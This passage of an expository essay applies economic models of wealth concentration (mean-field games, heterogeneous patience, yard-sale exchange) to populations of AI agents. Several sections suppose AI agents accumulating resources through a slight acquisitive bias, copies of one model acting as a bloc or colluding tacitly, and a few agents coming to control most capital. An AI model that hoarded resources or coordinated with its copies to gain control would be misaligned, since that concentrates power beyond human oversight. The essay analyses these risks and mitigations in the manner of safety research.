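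As the total grows without limit, however, holdings become relatively more equal rather than more concentrated. All the firms have the same bonus, and once they are large they grow at the same average speed. The gaps between them therefore become small compared with what they hold, and the Gini coefficient falls towards zero. With increasing returns, a firm that is ahead gains more from investing than one that is behind, so the gap can widen. A shared wish for more does not have that effect in this model, where luck moves a firm up or down by one level whatever its size. Luck that multiplies holdings can have a different effect, and in the extreme case of wealth condensation a few agents end up with almost everything.

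### Models that rule out dominance in advance

As with the theorems about a shared bias, a cap on holdings is enough to exclude a dominant agent. If the quality model has only 50 levels, an equilibrium exists even with θ = 1.5, without the decreasing returns that Adlakha and colleagues require. The absence of a dominant firm would then not be a finding, because the cap rules one out. Solving such a model on a computer requires capping the levels somewhere, so a sensible check is to raise the cap and see whether the agents gather just below the new one.

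The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) recommends the oblivious approach as an approximation for industries with many firms, none of them particularly large. Using the approach to show that AI agents will stay small would be circular, because it already assumes that no agent is particularly large.

### One large agent among many small ones

If one agent is already large, the modeller can treat it separately from the rest of the population. *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (Carmona and Zhu, 2014) does this with one major player and N minor ones. A minor player's costs and state depend on the major player's state as well as on the population distribution, and the major player's influence does not fade as N grows. The paper's example is a banking system with a few banks that are too big to fail.

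The minor players still take the population distribution as given, though it now depends on the random shocks to the major player. The major player does not take the distribution as given, because its choices affect all the minor players at once. The limit is therefore a game between the major player and a typical minor player, whose behaviour must reproduce the assumed distribution. Carmona and Zhu prove that the solution is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game for both kinds of player. More recent work, such as *Local well-posedness of general mean field game master equations* (2026), keeps this structure.

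In the shared-resource game, a large agent can steer the others by choosing first. Suppose it takes an amount Y per small agent, so that crowding depends on x̄ + Y, and let k = 1/2. Each small agent then takes (2 − Y)/3. Let the large agent's payoff, also measured per small agent, be Y − Y²/2 − (x̄ + Y)Y/2. If all agents choose at the same time, the large one takes 0.36 and each small one takes 0.55. If the large agent chooses first, it takes 0.40 because it knows the others will respond by taking less, and each small agent takes 0.53.

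A slight bias also matters more in a large agent. If a single small agent has a bonus of 0.02, it takes 0.02 more, with a negligible effect on the others. If the large agent has the same bonus and moves first, it takes 0.412, and every small agent loses 0.004. The large agent's share of the total rises only slightly, from 42.9 to 43.8 per cent, and most of that share comes from its size rather than its bias.

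*Strategic advantages in mean field games with a major player* (2020) gives equations for three other advantages a major player may have: planning much further ahead than the small players, controlling which actions are open to them, and being able to end the game. Control over others' actions seems the most worrying of these, since it does not depend on outcompeting anyone.

*Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub, 2015) models industries with several leading firms. Every firm monitors the dominant firms and treats the rest as an average. In the paper's computations, this approach generally performs well in highly concentrated markets. A modeller can use the same idea for a cryptocurrency miner with cheaper electricity than everyone else. But a model that starts with a major player can show only how much of the resource that player takes, and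 can't explain how a small agent becomes large.

### Luck that does not average out

Even if all agents are small, their behaviour may be correlated. Suppose that each of N agents takes a random amount with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If N agents act independently, each with variance σ², their average action has variance σ²/N. If every pair of agents instead has correlation ρ, the average varies as much as it would with N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. For 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.05, this is 10,000/500.95, or about 20.

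| Number of agents | Independent equivalent, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 |

When agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, adding more of them soon stops reducing the variation in their average, because they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents. With 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of the average is 1 per cent of a single agent's. With an illustrative correlation of 0.05, it is 22 per cent. Copies of one AI model that read the same news at the same time might well be more strongly correlated than this, while copies that work on unrelated tasks might hardly be correlated at all.

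Correlation often comes from a common shock. The model of bank lending that Carmona reviews includes one. The random part of each bank's reserves is

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{1-w^2}\,dW^i+w\,dW^0\right)$$

where $dW^i$ is the bank's own shock, $dW^0$ is the common shock and w is the weight of the common shock. The correlation between the shocks to two banks is w², so a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a weight of about 0.22. The individual shocks cancel out in the average as the number of banks grows, but the common one remains. Borrowing and lending pull each bank back towards the average, and yet they do nothing to steady the average itself, because what one bank borrows another lends.

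Mean-field games can include common shocks, which make the population distribution random. Agents then respond to the distribution that the shocks so far have produced. But the theorems about dominance do not automatically apply to games with common shocks. Adlakha and colleagues assume that random events affect each agent separately. Weintraub and colleagues note that their limit theorem does not hold with industry-wide shocks, although they extended their method to include such shocks.

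A common shock that doubles every agent's holdings, or adds the same amount to each, does not make the agents more unequal. The greater danger is its effect on total holdings, especially near a tipping point.

Correlated luck can push a population past a threshold that it would not reach through bias alone. In the market example, a bias of 0.04 left agents holding 1.04 on average, just below the 1.05 at which the market opens and everyone's holdings move to about 3. Suppose luck also changes each agent's holdings, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 independent agents, the average has a standard deviation of 0.001 and practically never reaches 1.05. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two agents' shocks, the standard deviation of the average is 0.022, and if the shocks are normally distributed, the average reaches 1.05 about one time in three.

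### Copies that share an objective

Agents can also act together on purpose. In a mean-field game, an agent considering whether to take less of a resource assumes that the others won't change what they do. This assumption fits poorly when a million copies of one AI system run the same strategy for the same goal, because changing the strategy changes what all of them do. Mean-field control, in which all agents follow one strategy chosen for their joint benefit, describes such copies better.

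Agents that share the same code do not necessarily act together. If each copy works for a different customer and cares only about that customer's results, the copies have the same strategy but competing objectives, and a game may still be the better model. The choice of model depends on whether the copies value one another's results, or at least choose as if their choices were linked.

The shared-resource game shows how much agents lose by failing to cooperate. Competing agents each take 1/(1 + k), but their joint payoff would be highest if each took 1/(1 + 2k). The table compares their payoffs with that maximum, leaving out the pleasure that biased agents take in holding more.

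| k | Taken when competing | Taken under joint control | Payoff lost by competing | Payoff lost with a bias of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 64% | 70% |

Most of the loss comes from competition rather than from the agents' slight bias toward greed. The bias adds somewhat to the loss, especially when crowding is strong, because the agents already take too much. Under joint control, the same bias would reduce the payoff by only 0.04 per cent. With k = 0.5, copies that share the bias and act together take 0.51 each, much less than the 0.67 that unbiased competitors take.

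### Overuse of a common resource

Unlike the resource in these examples, fish stocks, clean air and groundwater run down. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) studies a fishery in which a very large number of fishers each choose how quickly to raise or lower their effort. A fisher's catch is proportional to effort and to the remaining stock. The price of fish falls as the total catch rises, and both effort and changes in effort are costly. Without fishing, the stock would grow back to a natural maximum of 1.

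The stock starts at 0.7, with a warning line at 0.3 based on guidance from the World Wildlife Fund. When all fishers compete, the stock falls below that line. When they follow the strategy that is best for the group, it stays at around 0.5. The competing fishers deplete the stock because each correctly sees that fishing less alone would make no difference to it.

Dayanıklı and Laurière also solve two kinds of model that mix cooperation and competition. In one, every fisher is partly altruistic. In the other, some fishers cooperate fully with one another and the rest compete. The table shows where the stock ends up relative to the warning line.

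| Degree of competition | Every fisher partly competitive | That fraction of fishers fully competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above | above |
| 0.3 | above | above |
| 0.5 | above | below |
| 0.7 | above | below |
| 1 | below | below |

Making everyone 30 per cent altruistic keeps the stock above the threshold, but making half of the fishers fully cooperative does not. The competitive fishers are free riders. When they make up 30 per cent of the population, they increase their fishing effort, and the cooperative fishers cut theirs further to protect the stock.

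The mathematics of partial altruism also applies to agents whose choices are linked. A fisher with 30 per cent altruism calculates as if the average effort were 70 per cent fixed and 30 per cent dependent on its own strategy. An agent that expected 30 per cent of the population to copy its choice would solve the same problem, even if it cared only about itself. Some correlation between AI agents could therefore protect a shared resource if the agents take the correlation into account. If they ignore it, they overuse the resource just as independent competitors would.

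These results come from a single set of parameters over a short horizon, and they concern the resource stock, not the distribution of wealth. Dayanıklı and Laurière also point to evidence, associated with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, that real communities often avoid overuse through local rules and mutual restraint. A standard mean-field game leaves these out, so it may exaggerate how quickly a population ruins its commons.

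### Copies as a bloc

In the fishery, copies that cooperate with one another fish less, so outsiders benefit.

The shared-resource game shows why. When k = 1/2 and half of the agents are copies that maximize their joint payoff while the other half compete, the copies take 0.55 each and the outsiders 0.69. Under full competition, each agent takes 0.67 and has a payoff of 0.222. The copies raise their payoff to 0.228, but the outsiders gain more, reaching 0.238. The copies take less because each unit they take makes the resource more crowded for the rest of their group. Even if they move first and can count on the outsiders to take less in response, they take only 0.57 each.

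This restraint depends on the game, in which the bloc can only choose how much to take and gains no advantage from size. Suppose instead that payoffs rise with holdings to the power of 1.5, as in the quality model with increasing returns, and that 10,000 copies hold one unit each. Held separately, their units count for 10,000 in total. If the copies can pool them into a single holding, they count for 10,000^1.5, or one million. A bloc might also exclude outsiders from a market or restrict what they can do, like the major players described earlier. In either case, a model with one major player fits better than one with 10,000 small ones.

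Agents may also learn to support one another without a common goal, for instance by punishing those that undercut a high price. Economists call this tacit collusion. Weintraub and colleagues note that oblivious equilibria cannot represent it, because firms that look only at the long-run average do not react when a competitor stops cooperating.

A bloc also makes the usual measures of inequality misleading. If 10,000 copies hold equal amounts, the Gini coefficient among them is zero, even if they act as one and control most of an economy. Detecting this kind of concentration requires treating agents that act together as a single holder.

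## When some agents save slightly more than others

A small difference in how acquisitive agents are can matter much more than a small bias that all of them share. Economists have mostly studied differences in patience. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that households with different discount factors would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for households that live forever, face no risk and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

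### Why a tiny difference is enough

Suppose one unit of capital saved now becomes R units in the next period. An agent with discount factor β values those R units at about βR units today, so it accumulates capital if βR is above 1 and runs its capital down if βR is below 1. Capital has diminishing returns, so R falls as agents accumulate. It stops falling only when the most patient agent stops accumulating. At that point R equals 1 divided by that agent's discount factor, and every other agent is still running its capital down.

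The falling interest rate leaves only one winner. If the rate stayed constant, as Hayashi explains, households would split into those whose wealth shrinks towards nothing and those whose wealth grows without limit. Several households could then keep getting richer.

The size of the difference does not appear anywhere in this argument. A gap of 0.0001 between two discount factors leads to the same final distribution as a gap of 0.1, but it takes much longer. With log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, the ratio between two agents' wealth changes each period by the ratio of their discount factors, whatever the interest rate. (Wealth here includes the value of future income, which agents can borrow against.)

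| Discount factors | Periods until the less patient agent's relative wealth halves |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 17 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 68 |
| 0.99 and 0.989 | 686 |
| 0.99 and 0.9899 | about 6,900 |

If a period is a year, the last two rows hardly matter in practice. Software agents can decide far more often than that, but this alone does not speed up the process. Two agents with yearly discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 take 68 years to diverge by half whether they decide daily or yearly. In reinforcement learning, however, designers usually set the discount factor per step, so at one step a day, 686 periods would pass in less than two years.

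Becker's result also shows that the concentration of capital can change far more than the total. In an example economy, capital earns a third of output, a tenth of the capital wears out every year, and all households have the same amount of capital and a discount factor of 0.98. If one household's discount factor rises to 0.99, total capital eventually rises by only 14 per cent, but that household owns all of it. The other households' wages rise by about 5 per cent, but they lose their income from capital, so they consume about 4 per cent less than before.

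In this economy the most patient household alone determines the long-run total, so the average bias in a population does not reliably predict the total or the concentration. A single household that owned all the capital would notice that its saving lowers the interest rate, but a mean-field model assumes that every agent takes the rate as given. This problem disappears if, say, 1 per cent of a very large population shares the highest discount factor. Together these households own all the capital, each is small compared with the whole, and the Gini coefficient for capital is at least 0.99.

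### What luck changes

Households in Becker's model have no reason to keep a reserve, because they face no risk. The standard models of unequal households add random income, but Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, prove that these models cannot produce the very rich. If agents live forever, saving carries no risk and each agent's discount factor is constant, the upper tail of the wealth distribution is no heavier than that of income. Light-tailed incomes therefore lead to light-tailed wealth, and if incomes have a Pareto tail, the exponent for wealth is at least as high.

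An agent in this model holds $a_t$ at the start of a period, consumes $c_t$, and receives a random income in the next:

$$a_{t+1}=R(a_t-c_t)+y_{t+1}$$

The proof begins with the interest rate. If βR were 1 or more, agents with random incomes would let their consumption grow without limit, and no economy with finite average wealth could supply it. So βR must be below 1 in equilibrium. Stachurski and Toda then show that sufficiently rich agents consume more than their interest income, as long as their aversion to risk (relative to their consumption) stays bounded as they get richer. For these agents,

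$$a_{t+1}\le \lambda a_t+y_{t+1},\qquad \lambda<1$$

A windfall therefore shrinks over time. If λ is 0.99, at most half of it is left after 69 periods, and an agent can stay rich only through repeated good luck with its income.

The theorem is relevant when all agents share the bias. If they all become slightly more patient, the interest rate has to fall until βR is below 1 again, and the tail of wealth still can't be heavier than that of income. In household data, however, wealth has the heavier tail. Stachurski and Toda cite Pareto exponents of about 1.5 for wealth and 2 to 3 for income. An early model by the economist Rao Aiyagari also gave a Gini coefficient of 0.32 for wealth, when the actual figure was about 0.8.

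Stachurski and Toda add that the theorem still holds when there are several types of agent with different discount factors. This is compatible with Becker's result, despite appearances, because a light tail can occur alongside highly concentrated wealth. For example, if 1 per cent of agents own everything in equal parts, each holds 100 times the average and nobody holds more, so there is no Pareto tail. The theorem limits how far the very richest can pull away from everyone else, but not how much a patient minority holds.

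### Lifetimes against differences in patience

Relaxing any one of the three conditions can produce a Pareto tail. Random returns on savings are one way, and death is another. Stachurski and Toda work out an example in which a fraction p of agents dies every period and newborn agents take their place. All agents receive constant incomes and lend to one another at the interest rate R. An agent's wealth, including the value of its future income, grows each period by the factor

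$$G=(\beta R)^{1/\eta}$$

where η measures aversion to risk and equals 1 for log utility. A fraction $(1-p)^n$ of agents survives for n periods, by which time their wealth has grown by $G^n$. Each further period thus multiplies the wealth of the survivors by G and their number by 1 − p, and this pattern is a Pareto tail. Its exponent is

$$\alpha=-\eta\,\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(\beta R)}$$

If several types have βR above 1, the type with the smallest exponent determines the tail. The tail appears if and only if discount factors differ. When they are all equal, R settles at 1/β and nobody's wealth grows or shrinks.

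With log utility and 2 per cent of agents dying each period, a type with βR = 1.01 has a heavy-tailed wealth distribution, with an exponent of about 2.0. A member's wealth takes 70 periods to double, and about a quarter of members live that long. If βR is half a percentage point lower, at 1.005, doubling takes 139 periods, only 6 per cent of members live that long, and the tail is fairly thin, with an exponent of about 4.1.

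A modeller cannot choose βR freely, though, because the interest rate depends on how much everyone saves. Suppose all agents have equal incomes, but some have a discount factor of 0.99 and the rest 0.98. If 1 per cent of agents have the higher discount factor, solving for the interest rate gives R = 1.020 and βR = 1.01 for these patient agents, the first of the two cases above. If half are patient, their lending lowers R to 1.014, so their βR is only 1.004 and the exponent rises to 5.2.

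Wealth is not very concentrated here, even with an exponent of 2.0. The patient 1 per cent hold only 2 per cent of all wealth, because they start with the same wealth as everyone else and most of them die before theirs has grown much. Wealth becomes much more concentrated if agents live longer. The next table keeps the patient type at 1 per cent of the population and the discount factors at 0.99 and 0.98.

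| Agents dying each period | Average lifetime in periods | Pareto exponent | Wealth held by the patient 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 2.03 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.01 | 90% |

The agents' biases are identical in every row, so the rows differ only because of the agents' lifetimes. Patient agents' wealth grows about 1 per cent a period faster than the others'. If 2 per cent of them die each period, the deaths keep the group's wealth small. If only 0.1 per cent die, the group's wealth builds up until the interest rate falls far enough to stop the growth. A difference in patience is therefore "slight" only relative to turnover, and among very long-lived agents almost any difference has a large effect.

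A population can also change because new agents keep arriving while the old ones stay. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study immortal agents who enter the economy with nothing. They prove that, if capital and labour can replace each other in production and utility has a standard form, there is exactly one long-run equilibrium in per-person terms. In some economies the most patient agents own all the capital, as in Becker's model, while in others less patient agents own some too. A likely reason is that existing agents must keep accumulating capital to hold the amount per person steady. That requires a higher interest rate, which can make saving worthwhile for less patient agents.

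### The spread that matches actual inequality

In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith gave the best-known answer to how large a difference in saving a realistic economy would need. Their economy has a very large number of households that gain and lose jobs at random, and it alternates between booms and recessions, which are common shocks. To forecast interest rates and wages exactly, a household must track the whole distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith found that average wealth is almost enough, which made the model solvable and later made it a natural test for agents that learn.

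The model produced far too little inequality when all agents had the same discount factor. Krusell and Smith then let each agent's quarterly discount factor switch at random among 0.9858, 0.9894 and 0.9930, about once a generation.

| | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Identical discount factors | 0.25 | 3% |
| Three discount factors | 0.82 | 24% |
| US data at the time | 0.79 | 30% |

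The most and least patient households differ by less than three percentage points a year, but the share of the richest 1 per cent rises eightfold. The impossibility theorem does not apply because households' discount factors change over time. According to Stachurski and Toda, later work by Toda proved that random changes in patience can produce a Pareto tail even without income risk, but that the exponent is highly sensitive to how the modeller sets those changes. The 24 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than the general finding that small differences in patience can have a large effect.

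Carroll, Slacalek and colleagues (2017), in *The distribution of wealth and the marginal propensity to consume*, found a similar result using a more realistic description of household incomes, in which some shocks are permanent and others are temporary. Permanent shocks already make wealth more unequal, but not as unequal as in the US surveys they use, where the richest 1 per cent hold about a third of all wealth and the bottom 60 per cent only 2 or 3 per cent. The model matches the surveys when households' discount factors range from roughly 0.98 to 0.99 per quarter. If a working life lasts 40 years, or 160 quarters, about 0.6 per cent of workers retire each quarter. The difference in discount factors is larger than this, so it is not so small by the comparison with turnover above.

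Carroll and colleagues chose the spread to make the model match the wealth data, so the match is not evidence that patience makes people rich. They say that the discount factor stands in for many other differences, including age, attitudes to risk, optimism and returns on savings. Differences in beliefs about future economic growth work just as well. A household that expects slow growth saves like a patient one. By the same logic, an agent could build up resources because its forecast is slightly pessimistic, without valuing them more than other agents do.

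### A direct taste for wealth

A small bonus for holding resources is closer to what people usually mean by an acquisitive bias. Economists call it the spirit of capitalism, after the sociologist Max Weber, and model it by letting households value wealth as well as consumption. This raises inequality in some models and lowers it in others.

Luo and Young (2009), in *The Wealth Distribution and the Demand for Status*, added a taste for wealth as a source of status to a model in which households face risks they can't insure against, and found that it made wealth more equal. The effect was smaller if wealth was a luxury good, meaning that households care about it more as they get richer, but no version of the model with this taste had a higher Gini coefficient than the model without it.

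Francis (2008), in *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, found the opposite. Households in this model work from 25, retire at 65 and die at 80. In each year they get the satisfaction

$$-\frac{1}{C}+\frac{(S+g)^{1-a}}{1-a}$$

from consuming C and keeping S. (When a = 1, the second term becomes log(S + g).) The number a, which is below 2, sets how quickly a household tires of extra wealth compared with extra consumption, and g keeps poor households from caring much about wealth. The table gives three of the cases that Francis simulated.

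| a | g | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $75,000 | 0.66 | just under 13% |
| 1.0 | $500,000 | 0.68 | about 13% |
| 1.7 | $500,000 | 0.85 | 18% |

All of these are more unequal than the same model without the taste for wealth. Inequality is higher in the last row than in the second, even though the taste is weaker there because satisfaction from wealth fades faster. In the last year of life, a household keeps something only if it can consume more than $g^{a/2}$. If all amounts are in dollars, that threshold is about $700 in the second row, which nearly everyone exceeds, and about $70,000 in the last. A strong taste therefore makes almost everyone save, which raises inequality less than a weak taste that mostly affects people with high incomes. Part of the high Gini coefficient in the last row also comes from poorer households that borrow.

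Francis finds that the taste does not fully explain the concentration of wealth. With a = 1 and g = $500,000, the richest 1 per cent of 65-year-olds hold 8.8 per cent of their age group's wealth, compared with 32 per cent in the data.

The two papers differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Francis adds satisfaction from wealth to satisfaction from consumption, and notes that an earlier version of Luo and Young's model multiplied the two. Francis also keeps the interest rate fixed, so extra saving by the rich does not lower their returns. The most important difference may be which households have a taste for wealth. If poor households have it too, they build up extra savings, which narrows the relative gap between them and the rich.

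### When a shared taste divides the population

A taste for wealth can produce extreme concentration even if every household has the same taste. Michau, Ono and Schlegl (2023), in *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality*, show this for immortal households that treat wealth as a luxury. If the interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate, households above a threshold level of wealth get richer without limit, and those below it fall to a low level. If the interest rate is lower than the growth rate, all households converge to the same wealth.

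A simplified example shows where the threshold comes from. In an economy with no growth and a fixed interest rate of 4 per cent, agents discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Each agent earns a wage of 1 a year, has log utility from consumption and cannot borrow. It also gets a small bonus b every year for each unit of wealth. If it saves one more unit and reinvests the interest, the bonus on it grows at 4 per cent a year while the agent discounts it at 5 per cent, so saving the unit is worth b/0.01 in total. Consuming the unit now is worth 1/c to an agent that already consumes c. The agent therefore never consumes more than 0.01/b a year, however rich it is, and saves any income above that amount.

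| Bonus b | Most the agent will consume in a year | Wealth above which it keeps accumulating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 225 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.010 | 1 | 0 |

With a bonus of 0.001, an extra year's wages in savings is worth only as much to the agent as a 0.1 per cent rise in consumption. Yet at this bonus, an agent that starts with 250 has about 1,590 after a century, while one that starts with 200 gradually spends its savings and ends up living on its wage. With a bonus ten times as large, any agent with some wealth keeps accumulating more.

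In the quality model with decreasing returns, a shared bonus had the opposite effect, because firms of every size grew by the same steps. Savings, by contrast, earn interest in proportion to the amount saved, so a richer agent gains more each year at the same interest rate. The bonus also invalidates the key step in the impossibility theorem, that sufficiently rich agents consume more than their interest.

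If many agents accumulated wealth, the interest rate would not stay at 4 per cent, and Michau and colleagues work out what happens when it responds. If the taste is strong enough, households that all hold the same amount save so much that the interest rate falls below the growth rate, and an equal distribution can last. Only when the taste is weaker can the outcome be extremely unequal, with a vanishing fraction of households holding almost unlimited wealth and the rest holding little. For some strengths of the taste both outcomes are possible, and an economy that already has some very rich households tends towards the unequal one.

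So a slight shared taste can be worse for equality than a strong one. The concentration of wealth need not hurt poor households in this model, because the rich hold their wealth as productive capital, which raises wages. But very few households end up controlling that capital, which matters more than wages for the question of power.

Families probably do not keep this taste forever, so Michau and colleagues also simulate a version in which it comes and goes. A fifth of households have it at any time, and it lasts three generations on average. They solve this version as a mean-field game and match it to the actual upper tail of the wealth distribution. Families get richer while they have the taste and slowly spend their fortunes once they lose it, which limits the concentration of wealth much as death does in Stachurski and Toda's example.

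### From households to software agents

Modellers fitted these economies to households. They chose the spread of 0.98 to 0.99 to make one particular model reproduce American wealth, given American wages and lifespans, and there is no reason to expect AI agents to have the same spread. The mechanism might still apply to AI agents, but only to those that resemble savers in a few respects.

Becker's argument applies only to agents that keep their earnings, reinvest them and decide for themselves how much to spend. If an operator gives an agent a budget for each task and takes back whatever is left, the agent cannot accumulate anything, so its patience has no effect on who holds resources.

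Lifetimes are harder to judge. Software does not age, but developers replace their models every few months. This looks like very high turnover, but whether it is depends on where a retired agent's holdings go. If they return to a common pool, turnover is high and small differences in patience have little time to affect holdings. If they pass to a successor with the same tendencies, the account is in effect immortal, and the last row of the table on lifetimes is closer to the truth than the first.

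Wages also make the outcomes in household models milder. The impatient households in Becker's economy lose all their capital but keep their wages, so their consumption falls only slightly. An AI agent whose whole income comes from the resources it holds would have no income left if it lost them.

The most patient agents might be a million copies of one AI model with the same discount factor. Together they could come to own most of the wealth, even if they never coordinate.

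If the differences are small, a small charge can offset them. In the example with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, charging only the patient agents about 1 per cent of their holdings per period would cancel their advantage. A regulator could not observe patience directly and would have to charge large holders instead. Michau and colleagues simulate such a policy for households, with a yearly tax of 2 per cent on wealth above $10 million that pays for transfers to the poor. The tax persistently reduces wealth inequality, but it also permanently lowers the capital stock, and with it the wages of later generations.

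## Concentration that arises from chance

Luck alone can make a few agents rich, even if all agents are equally patient, nobody tries to gather more than anyone else and every exchange is fair. So if a few AI agents came to hold most of a population's resources, this would not by itself be evidence of an acquisitive bias.

### Fair bets with one winner

The simplest example is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002. At each step, two randomly chosen agents bet a fraction f of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss.

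Suppose that f = 0.2 and the poorer agent holds 100. It ends up with 120 or 80, so its expected wealth is still 100. But a win and a loss, in either order, leave it with 96. An agent that wins as often as it loses therefore loses an average of about 2 per cent of its wealth per bet (√(1.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.98), and about half of it after 34 bets. If its opponent holds 1,000, the same coin toss puts only 2 per cent of the opponent's wealth at risk, and the corresponding loss is about 0.02 per cent per bet. Average wealth stays the same because a few agents with long winning streaks gain what the others lose.

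Eventually one agent holds almost all the wealth. Because the bets are fair, each agent's chance of being the winner equals its starting share. An agent that starts with 10 per cent of the wealth has a 10 per cent chance, and if all agents start equal, they all have the same chance.

Wealth can concentrate even when the odds favour the poorer agent. Bruce Boghosian's Scientific American article *Is Inequality Inevitable?* gives an example in which the poorer agent gains 20 per cent of its wealth if it wins and loses 17 per cent if it loses. It gains 1.5 per cent per bet on average, but five wins and five losses reduce a wealth of 100 to 98.02. In a simulation of 1,000 such agents, one ends up with nearly all the wealth.

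For a very large population, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, describe the process with a single equation:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t}=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w^2}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(w,X)^2\bigr]\,P\Bigr]$$

Here P is the density of agents with wealth w, X is the wealth of a random opponent, and γ measures how large and frequent the bets are. This is a Fokker–Planck equation like the one in a mean-field game, but it has no accompanying Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation because the agents do not choose anything. It has no drift term because nobody gains or loses on average. Boghosian and two colleagues had already proved that the Gini coefficient never falls under this equation and approaches 1.

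Running the same population several times would help separate luck from bias. Under the yard-sale rule, the winner changes from run to run. If a bias helped some agents accumulate resources, those agents would win more often than their starting shares predict.

### A slight advantage for the rich

Real economies do not end up with a single owner, so Boghosian and colleagues add redistribution. Every agent pays a tax on its wealth at rate τ, and all agents receive equal shares of the proceeds. Even a very small tax prevents one agent from owning everything. If each bet stakes 1 per cent of the poorer agent's wealth, a tax of 0.002 per cent per bet lowers the long-run Gini coefficient from 1 to about 0.52. A tax a tenth as large lowers it to about 0.81. In both cases the largest fortunes are too rare for any single agent to matter in a large population.

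Next they bias the coin in favour of the richer agent. Its advantage is proportional to the gap in wealth between the two agents, and the number ζ measures how strong the advantage is. In the long run, the share of all wealth that ends up with a vanishing fraction of the agents is

$$c_\infty=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \zeta\le\tau\\[2pt] 1-\tau/\zeta & \text{if } \zeta>\tau\end{cases}$$

Physicists call this wealth condensation, by analogy with a vapour that turns into droplets once it is cold enough. With τ = 0.2 and ζ = 0.4, half of all wealth condenses. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, also work out how fast this happens. The condensed share c follows a logistic equation, the same one that describes a population growing towards a limit:

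$$\frac{dc}{dt}=c\,\bigl[\zeta(1-c)-\tau\bigr]$$

The table applies both formulas to stakes of 1 per cent, with τ = 0.2, which is the tax of 0.002 per cent per bet. The second column is for an opponent poorer by one average holding. The last column starts from a condensed share of 1 per cent.

| ζ | Richer agent's chance of winning | Share that condenses | Bets per agent until half of that share has formed |
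|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50.1% | 0% | – |
| 0.21 | 50.105% | 5% | 1.3 million |
| 0.25 | 50.125% | 20% | 590,000 |
| 0.40 | 50.2% | 50% | 190,000 |

An edge of 0.2 percentage points is thus enough for half of all wealth to condense, though only after a great many bets. Just above the threshold, the condensed share is small and forms slowly.

These numbers do not apply to very large populations. The richer agent's advantage grows with the gap in wealth, so at ζ = 0.4 an agent 250 average holdings ahead would win every bet. In a population of about 500, an agent with half of all wealth is that far ahead. In a population of a million, even an agent that never lost would gain at most 0.01 of an average holding per bet, and the tax would stop its growth at 500 average holdings, or 0.05 per cent of the total. The formula applies to large populations only if stakes are much smaller, so that each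 agent makes far more bets.

The outcome also depends on the form of the advantage. Boghosian and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier model by the physicist Cristian Moukarzel and others, in which the richer agent has the same edge however small the wealth gap. In that model, the population jumps straight from no condensation to one agent owning everything.

Richer agents' advantage could come from cheaper credit or better information. This is different from a desire for more, and agents without that desire would benefit from the advantage just as much.

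### Random growth with exchange

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, study luck in investment instead of luck in trade. Each agent's wealth grows or shrinks by a random percentage, and agents also spend part of their wealth on what others produce. If everyone trades equally with everyone else, the wealth W of agent i follows

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt}=\eta_i(t)\,W_i+J\,(\overline{W}-W_i)$$

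where η is the random growth rate, with variance 2σ², J is the fraction of wealth that agents spend per year, and W̄ is average wealth. Random growth drives agents apart, and exchange pulls them back towards the average. The long-run distribution has a Pareto tail with the exponent

$$\alpha=1+\frac{J}{\sigma^2}$$

More exchange makes holdings more equal, and more volatile investments make them less equal. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest a σ of about 10 per cent over one year, which gives the following values.

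| Wealth spent per year (J) | Pareto exponent | Gini coefficient | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 0.38 | 7% |
| 1% | 2 | 0.50 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.64 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.88 | 69% |

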